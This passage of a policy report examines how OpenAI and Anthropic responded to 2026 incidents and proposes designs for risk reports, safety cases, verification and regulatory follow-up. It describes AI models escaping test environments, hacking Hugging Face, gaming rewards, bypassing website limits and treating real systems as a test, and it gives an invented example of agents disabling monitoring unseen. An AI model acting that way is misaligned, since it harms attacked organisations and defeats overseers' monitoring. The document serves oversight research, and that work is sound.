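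Private contacts between the companies might have achieved the same thing, but Cotra writes that developers find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors. She thinks they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, although most reports leave out the practical detail a rival would need.

Anthropic's later changes are harder to attribute to a published warning. By the end of August, Anthropic had built a system that blocks an attempted escape before the model can carry it out. It had also asked outside testers to replace "You do not have internet access" in their instructions with "You should not access the internet". Claude had taken the old wording as fact, and so had treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. These changes mostly addressed faults in Anthropic's own tests, so the accidents were the direct cause. Anthropic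 did credit OpenAI's disclosure with showing the need to strengthen the sealed environments themselves, since OpenAI's models had escaped from theirs through a previously unknown flaw.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

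Publicity is a weak explanation for the pause, even though OpenAI had already told the public about the hack. OpenAI says it acted immediately after the hack, halting research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It pointed to Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development of any model that reached the critical level.

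The two accounts differ in emphasis, since OpenAI's own announcement listed the hack first. Both give more weight to things the company knew internally, an accident and a test result, without needing a warning from outsiders.

OpenAI's published framework and a new California law may have contributed indirectly to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI first published the framework in 2023. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine a company for breaking its own framework.

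Lawmakers were also discussing new legislation. An article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act and lawmakers' calls for measures after the security incidents. These discussions could have encouraged OpenAI to act quickly and announce what it had done. But OpenAI did not give them as a reason, and the accident and the test result are enough to explain the pause.

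OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Despite the changes, the company disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reports. The second escape could mean that the first repairs were inadequate, or that better monitoring was catching more escapes.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in August and attributed the pause to the summer's incidents. But it had also slowed down earlier in the year, before any of those incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic evidently slows down sometimes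 because of problems it finds through its own monitoring, so the August pause may not have been a response to publicity.

Anthropic's published warnings seem to have changed its practices less than the accidents did. The company traced the July break-ins partly to two weaknesses it had described in earlier system cards: its models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The April overhaul dealt with flaws in training that Anthropic thinks contribute to such behaviour, and the company suspects that the overhaul prevented worse incidents. But Anthropic added several layers of protection to its hacking tests only after its models had attacked real organisations.

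### The end of live web access in October

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions, both in tests and during internal use. By then, Anthropic had already cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Reactions to the report therefore cannot have caused the change, and the incidents most likely did.

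The episode also indicates that Anthropic had applied what it learned in July narrowly. In August it said that hacking tests should have no internet access by default, and that it was following this rule itself. Other internal tests evidently kept internet access until Claude misused it there too.

### September's offers to admit outside evaluators

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more public attention than any risk report. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported on September 9 that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, had replied that Coxon was correct. Within days, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress and promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have.

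Amodei said that two things had convinced him, the Hugging Face hack and the much faster advance of AI since roughly the summer. He did not include Coxon's resignation, although it came before the essay. Anthropic had also written on August 31 that it would say more within weeks about how it could help the whole industry slow down. The resignation may have affected the timing or tone of the essay, but the company was working on the subject before Coxon left.

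A change can more plausibly be traced to the published accounts of the hack. Amodei's company, Anthropic, did not develop the models that carried it out, and he drew on METR's public investigation to describe how the agents had behaved. He argued that every developer should act as if the hack had happened to it. But only one of his two reasons came from published accounts, because Anthropic could observe the other, the acceleration, in its own work.

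Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a response to Anthropic's. If so, a rival's promise influenced OpenAI more than any new information about risk did. Companies may compete to look careful, which the transparency scorecards are meant to encourage.

On September 29, six developers signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord came too late to have prompted the pledges, but it may have helped turn them into contracts. When METR's team began work in October, Anthropic cited both its own promise and the accord. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators and presented them as a way of meeting the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed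 the agreements but judged that they fell short of what Altman had promised.

The accord put only mild pressure on the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks later, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. September's public alarm can explain a promise of access more easily than it can explain the terms the companies later negotiated.

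### An order that worked at once

A developer may respond very differently when a government gives an order, as an episode from June shows. After a report by Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's models, Anthropic at first took the position that "this is not a real issue", according to one unnamed source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The source was familiar with the administration's side of the dispute, so the account may be unfair to Anthropic.

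On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two of its models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that the company went further than the order and suspended both models for every customer.

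The order clearly caused this change. We can learn little from it about published warnings, because officials and companies exchanged the early concerns largely in private, but it does show that developers faced real government pressure in 2026. A company that saw this in June had reason to take officials seriously in August, even though President Trump publicly dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a "HOAX".

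Speed is also a poor measure of a response's quality. The order cut off all users of two models within a day, while Anthropic's July review found a fault and led to specific repairs.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter

On August 31, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. According to the FSB (2026), the most immediate concern was that frontier AI would make cyberattacks more dangerous. Bailey asked governments to prioritize "appropriate steps" to support the safe release and use of models. He asked financial firms to make sure that they could recover from an attack and that their main technology suppliers were resilient.

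None of the changes described above can be traced to the letter. OpenAI had already paused its training, and Anthropic published its account of the summer's changes on the same day as the letter. The letter was not one of the two reasons Amodei gave a fortnight later. The White House accord came four weeks after the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter led to it.

The letter may have had more effect outside AI companies. Bailey was writing to governments, so the first results would be actions such as a finance ministry pressing for tests before a model's release, or a supervisor asking banks for better recovery plans. A developer might not hear about either, let alone announce it. The FSB's summary of the letter also gives no deadline and doesn't specify the "appropriate steps", so nobody could easily show that a government had ignored Bailey, whereas the European Systemic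 Risk Board could show that Denmark had ignored the Board.

### Calls for a pause

Coxon also asked developers to pause, a much bigger request than outside evaluators, and they did not pause. Before he resigned, Axios had already written of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, though he still wanted to slow down.

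Public calls for a pause go back to at least 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He says he changed his mind because of the models and what they had done. The earlier warnings may have made the idea familiar, but such influence is almost impossible to trace.

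Developers' own statements have also become more alarming. In September, Amodei said he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One might expect a company that believes this to do more than give evaluators access and slow some of its training. Anthropic says that stopping alone would hand the lead to others, but its critics disagree.

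### Are the companies warning the public or writing their own rules?

Sceptics think that developers issue warnings partly to influence how governments regulate them. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points to the midterm elections and to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

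In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public.

Anthropic's proposals for legislation give this argument some support. According to The Decoder, they would require a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already publishes one every three to six months, so such a law would burden its rivals more. An industry-wide limit on the pace of AI development could also help whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated slowing is that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

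But some of the proposals would restrict Anthropic too. One is a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no developer could pick the most lenient one. Anthropic would then lose its current control over who reviews its work.

The companies reply that they have acted for longer and given up more than the sceptics say. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to training that OpenAI had paused. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also argues that setting an example can change other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those employers then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

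Both sides could be right, since a sincere warning can also be good for business. The April freeze is better evidence of sincerity than anything the companies said in September, because Anthropic gave up time before there was any public alarm. However, the only source for the freeze is a post Anthropic wrote to defend its conduct after the incidents.

How far to trust the companies' explanations also depends on their motives. Anthropic's account of its July search is fairly credible because it was embarrassing to admit that a competitor's report had prompted the search and that the company had missed break-ins going back to April. OpenAI had more to gain from saying that its own framework required it to pause, since that made the pause look like proof that the framework worked.

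## How should a report be designed so that its warnings get an answer?

A warning is most likely to get an answer if it names a company, asks for a specific change by a set date, and reaches someone who can require that change. No report on frontier AI yet does all of this. Researchers and British MPs have proposed most of the missing features, but each has a drawback, and some could make reports less informative.

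### Who should write it?

Developers know the most about their models and have the most to lose from a blunt report. Outside evaluators can be blunter, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluations typically happen when a company volunteers for them or pays for them, so the company controls the terms. The paper also raises concerns about evaluators who work inside a company. If evaluation on the developer's terms becomes the norm, it may mainly serve the developer's purposes.

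A public body with a legal right to information would not need an invitation. It is less clear whether that body should also enforce the rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the British AI Security Institute (AISI) should become an independent technical body rather than a regulator. Engineers may speak more freely to somebody who can't fine their employer. But Hungary's central bank warned about foreign-currency loans before 2008 without any power to restrict them, and an AI institute would be in the same position if no regulator could act on its warnings.

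One solution is to divide the work. Developers would report on themselves, a technical institute with a right of access would check those reports and write one on the whole industry, and a regulator would have to respond publicly to each of the institute's warnings. This would be slower and more expensive than a single agency, but the institute could criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

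### When should it come out?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a developer to report on the models it uses in-house. The developer could add a section to the system card for each new model, which is convenient because it already writes the card. But a system card would probably leave out work that isn't tied to any one release, such as running evaluations or doing AI research. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report, due whenever the developer's use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

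That leaves open what counts as a significant change. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues give a more exact rule in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, their reporting standard for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It depends on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover whether a model could do serious harm (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether permissions and monitoring would let it (opportunity). The developer then asks three questions:

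1. Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards? If not, the developer need only do what the law requires.
2. Has anything undermined the last safety case? A serious unforeseen incident could do so, and so could an increase in means, motive or opportunity. The developer then has 14 days to send the regulator an update.
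3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, another is due, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

Suppose a developer files a routine report on January 1 and starts using a much stronger model in-house on January 10. On a fixed quarterly schedule, the regulator would first read about the model 81 days later, on April 1. Under the IAPS rule, the regulator would have a report by January 24. If the developer reported only at release, the regulator might never hear of the model.

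Under the IAPS standard, the length of a report also depends on how much has changed. After a quarter with little change, a developer could mostly confirm its earlier argument and update a few figures, such as how many people have access to the model. If the model had become much more capable, the developer would have to supply new tests of its safeguards.

The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) argues that how often companies report matters less than whether they report what is "material", or important enough to affect a decision. Its model is a 2023 US rule that requires listed companies to announce a material cyberattack within four business days and to describe each year how they manage such risks. The paper proposes the same two duties for AI, combining urgent notices with a fixed schedule.

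Under American securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A small rise in the chance of a pandemic might not meet that test. The Council's researchers collected 7,856 urgent filings about AI that American companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings were almost entirely about commercial matters and rarely mentioned safety, although the researchers had not yet analysed the full texts. The IAPS test suits frontier AI better because it depends on whether the argument for safety still holds, regardless of the effect on the share price.

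When a report is due after a certain kind of event, the developer has to decide whether that event has happened. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and add that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, so they are worth keeping even if most quarterly reports are dull.

### What should the public see?

Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Delaney and colleagues would also put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because a description of how a company vets and monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee. They also point out the need to guard against a misbehaving AI model getting hold of the report and learning how its developer monitors it.

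When the standard for evaluating a model is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model failed it or whether officials ignored the failure. In August 2026, the White House was not releasing its framework for evaluating frontier models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government handed over 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

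A warning can be public even when most of the evidence is private. Readers need to know which company it concerns, roughly how serious the problem is, what the company has to do and by when. They don't need to know the method of attack. Gray Swan already does something similar by naming models but keeping its test questions private. Naming a model with weak safeguards could still attract attackers, so the developer might get two weeks to make repairs before publication, a period it should not be able to extend.

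A request for action has to be addressed to somebody specific, but pooled results are still useful. Companies may share more near misses if nobody publishes their names, and other developers can learn from a near miss without knowing whose it was.

Two rules in the IAPS standard would make the public text harder to water down. Developers would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, and explain why they left out any kind of evidence the standard recommends. Otherwise, readers can't tell a sensible omission from a gap. METR followed the second rule in its assessment of GPT-5 by stating that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

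### What should have to follow a warning?

Casper and colleagues found few documented responses to outside evaluations, then compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In their Belfer Center study, they conclude that frontier AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Each depends on the one before it. An evaluator without access can't find the problem, and if nobody verifies a repair, a developer can end the matter by announcing a fix in a press release.

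*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the powers and rules Britain would need. Four concern what officials can find out. Officials have no legal right of access to models, there is no independent verification of safety claims, and developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents. Three concern control. Britain has too few controls on internal deployment, training and containment, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for releases that can't be undone, such as a model that anyone can download. The other three concern definitions of acceptable risk, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

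The missing definitions affect almost everything else, because nobody can verify that a model is safe enough without a definition of "safe enough". Developers now largely set these thresholds themselves. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for that decision. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

The MPs value AISI's work but stress that it relies on voluntary cooperation. That doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. oliritchie likewise writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to.

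British ministers, unlike developers, already face deadlines to answer parliamentary committees. The government had two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, nobody in Parliament could set the company a deadline to fix anything, but the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister asking whether reporting rules and voluntary commitments were adequate. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she requested a reply within two weeks and said she would publish it. A minister can meet such a deadline with a vague answer, but that answer is then on record.

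Verification would also need its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. It also proposes legal protection for people who do safety research in good faith. Outside checks can find problems a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

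### The case against

Regular reports take time from people who would otherwise be making models safer. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse tests that the company runs anyway. Money is probably a minor concern for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, but specialist staff are scarcer, and a badly designed form could waste a lot of their time.

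Some disclosures could increase the danger. A report that a company had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research might prompt its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such figures only in rough form, or giving them only to regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

A law could also lock in poor measures. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on two tests of AI research and programming ability, but note that the best models may be approaching the maximum on both. A law that named those tests would force developers to keep publishing the scores even after they stopped distinguishing one model from another. A safer law would require a measure of research ability and let a technical body choose the test each year. Changing tests would make reports harder to compare over time, unless one or two reports included both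 the old and new tests.

Lawyers are likely to make reports less informative. An analysis cited by the Social Science Research Council found that 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2024. The Council judges these disclosures not yet particularly useful, and securities regulators repeatedly asked companies in writing for more detail. A frontier developer that expects a lawsuit would have the same reason to list every danger without explaining any. A company might also avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose. Regulators could reduce both temptations by penalising companies much more heavily for concealing a problem than for having one, and by letting evaluators do some of their early work in confidence.

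A more fundamental objection is that evaluation puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that experts can't agree on how to make AI safe, so companies should have to show that their systems are safe before they proceed. A regime in which evaluators must first find a danger puts the burden on the evaluators instead. A safety case partly answers this objection, because the developer has to argue that its system is safe. But under current laws, the developer can go ahead without anyone accepting that argument.

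The IAPS standard has a related weakness. A developer only has to argue that an internal model is not meaningfully riskier than public AI systems. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last one released, each step may look small, but after ten steps the risk is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will similarly excuse weak practices by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. A fixed limit would prevent this gradual increase in risk, which is another reason the committee's missing definition of acceptable risk matters.

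### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Much of this design comes from finance, where authorities have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. A bank supervisor can demand data from the banks it oversees, but most bodies that write about frontier AI can only request it from developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and that Britain has no jurisdiction over them in their home countries.

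There are also far fewer AI developers than banks, so it is feasible to examine each one closely, but averages are misleading. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so the worst result in the industry may matter more than the average.

Financial authorities can adjust tools such as the countercyclical capital buffer in small steps, and past crises give them some idea of how far to go. For AI, a regulator might require a developer to monitor a larger share of its agents' work as they become more capable. But nobody has established how much more monitoring would offset a given increase in capability, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to estimate it from. An official may therefore have to choose between asking for more tests, which may not be enough, and stopping a model, which may go further than the risk warrants.

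The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) took seven years to get from its first housing warnings to its final grades. The process was still useful because house prices change slowly. The length of the tasks AI models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, so an AI regulator would have to finish the same process in weeks.

Warnings about AI are easier to publish than warnings about banks. A frank report about a weak bank can make it fail by causing its depositors to panic. If customers leave an AI developer, its revenue may fall, but its models don't become more dangerous.

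### One finding from start to finish

The names, numbers and deadlines in this example are invented. A technical institute tests the internal agents of a developer called Northfield. In 24 of 400 test runs, the agents switch off their monitoring software, and in 18 of those 24, staff get no alert. The undetected rate is 18 ÷ 400, or 4.5%.

On March 2, the institute gives Northfield and the regulator the full evidence. On March 16, it publishes a short warning that names Northfield and gives the 4.5% figure but leaves out how the agents did it. The institute asks Northfield to bring the undetected rate below 0.5% for both agents that write code and agents that generate training data.

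Northfield has 30 days, until April 15, to act or explain why it won't. It answers that its coding agents can no longer change the monitoring software. It declines to change the agents that generate data, explaining that they run on computers with no internet connection and so can't harm anyone outside.

**Verification.** The institute runs 600 new tests on the coding agents and finds no undetected case. It needs that many because a short test proves little. If the true rate were still 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

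0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

With only 100 tests, the chance of passing would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 61%, so Northfield could easily have passed by luck. The institute uses tasks copied from real work, so the agents have less reason to suspect a test. It also checks Northfield's explanation and rejects it. The other computers are indeed offline, but Northfield uses the data they produce to train its next model, so an agent that tampered with the data could still do damage.

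**A public grade.** On May 20, the institute publishes two separate grades for Northfield, "fully compliant" on the coding agents and "insufficiently explained" on the others. On the ESRB's scale, these are worth 1 and 0. Averaging them with equal weight would give 0.5, or "partially compliant", and hide that Northfield had done nothing about half of the problem.

The regulator escalates by ordering Northfield to stop using agents to generate training data until they pass the same test. The order does not cover the coding agents. The repair Northfield has not made would cost $12 million, and the suspension costs it that much in six days, at $2 million a day. A single fine of $1 million would have cost Northfield less than the repair. Once the agents pass, the regulator lifts the order, and the next periodic report records what happened.

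The process takes 79 days from the first notice to the grades. At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by about 65% in that time. For a more dangerous finding, the regulator would need the power to impose a temporary restriction on the first day and review it later.

Today the case would stop at different points in different places:

| Step | Britain | California | European Union |
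|---|---|---|---|
| Test the internal agents | Only if Northfield agrees | Only if Northfield agrees | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, but may not have the power to test internal ones |
| Publish a named warning | AISI usually pools its results | The state keeps developers' reports on internal use confidential | No regular public warnings about named developers |
| Deadline to act or explain | None | None for an outsider's finding | None that follows automatically from a published finding |
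| Verify the repair | Voluntary | Voluntary | Possible if the Commission can evaluate the model |
| Publish a grade | None | None | None |
| Stop the unsafe use | AISI can only advise | The attorney general would have to go to court | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |

In Britain, Northfield could end the matter by refusing the institute access. In California, the finding would not count as a reportable incident if it came from a test designed to provoke deception. It might appear in a confidential summary, and the attorney general could seek a fine if Northfield had broken a promise in its own safety framework.

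The case might get furthest in the European Union, but Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use. Even if it does cover internal use, keeping a model off the European market would put little direct pressure on Northfield to fix agents it never intended to sell.
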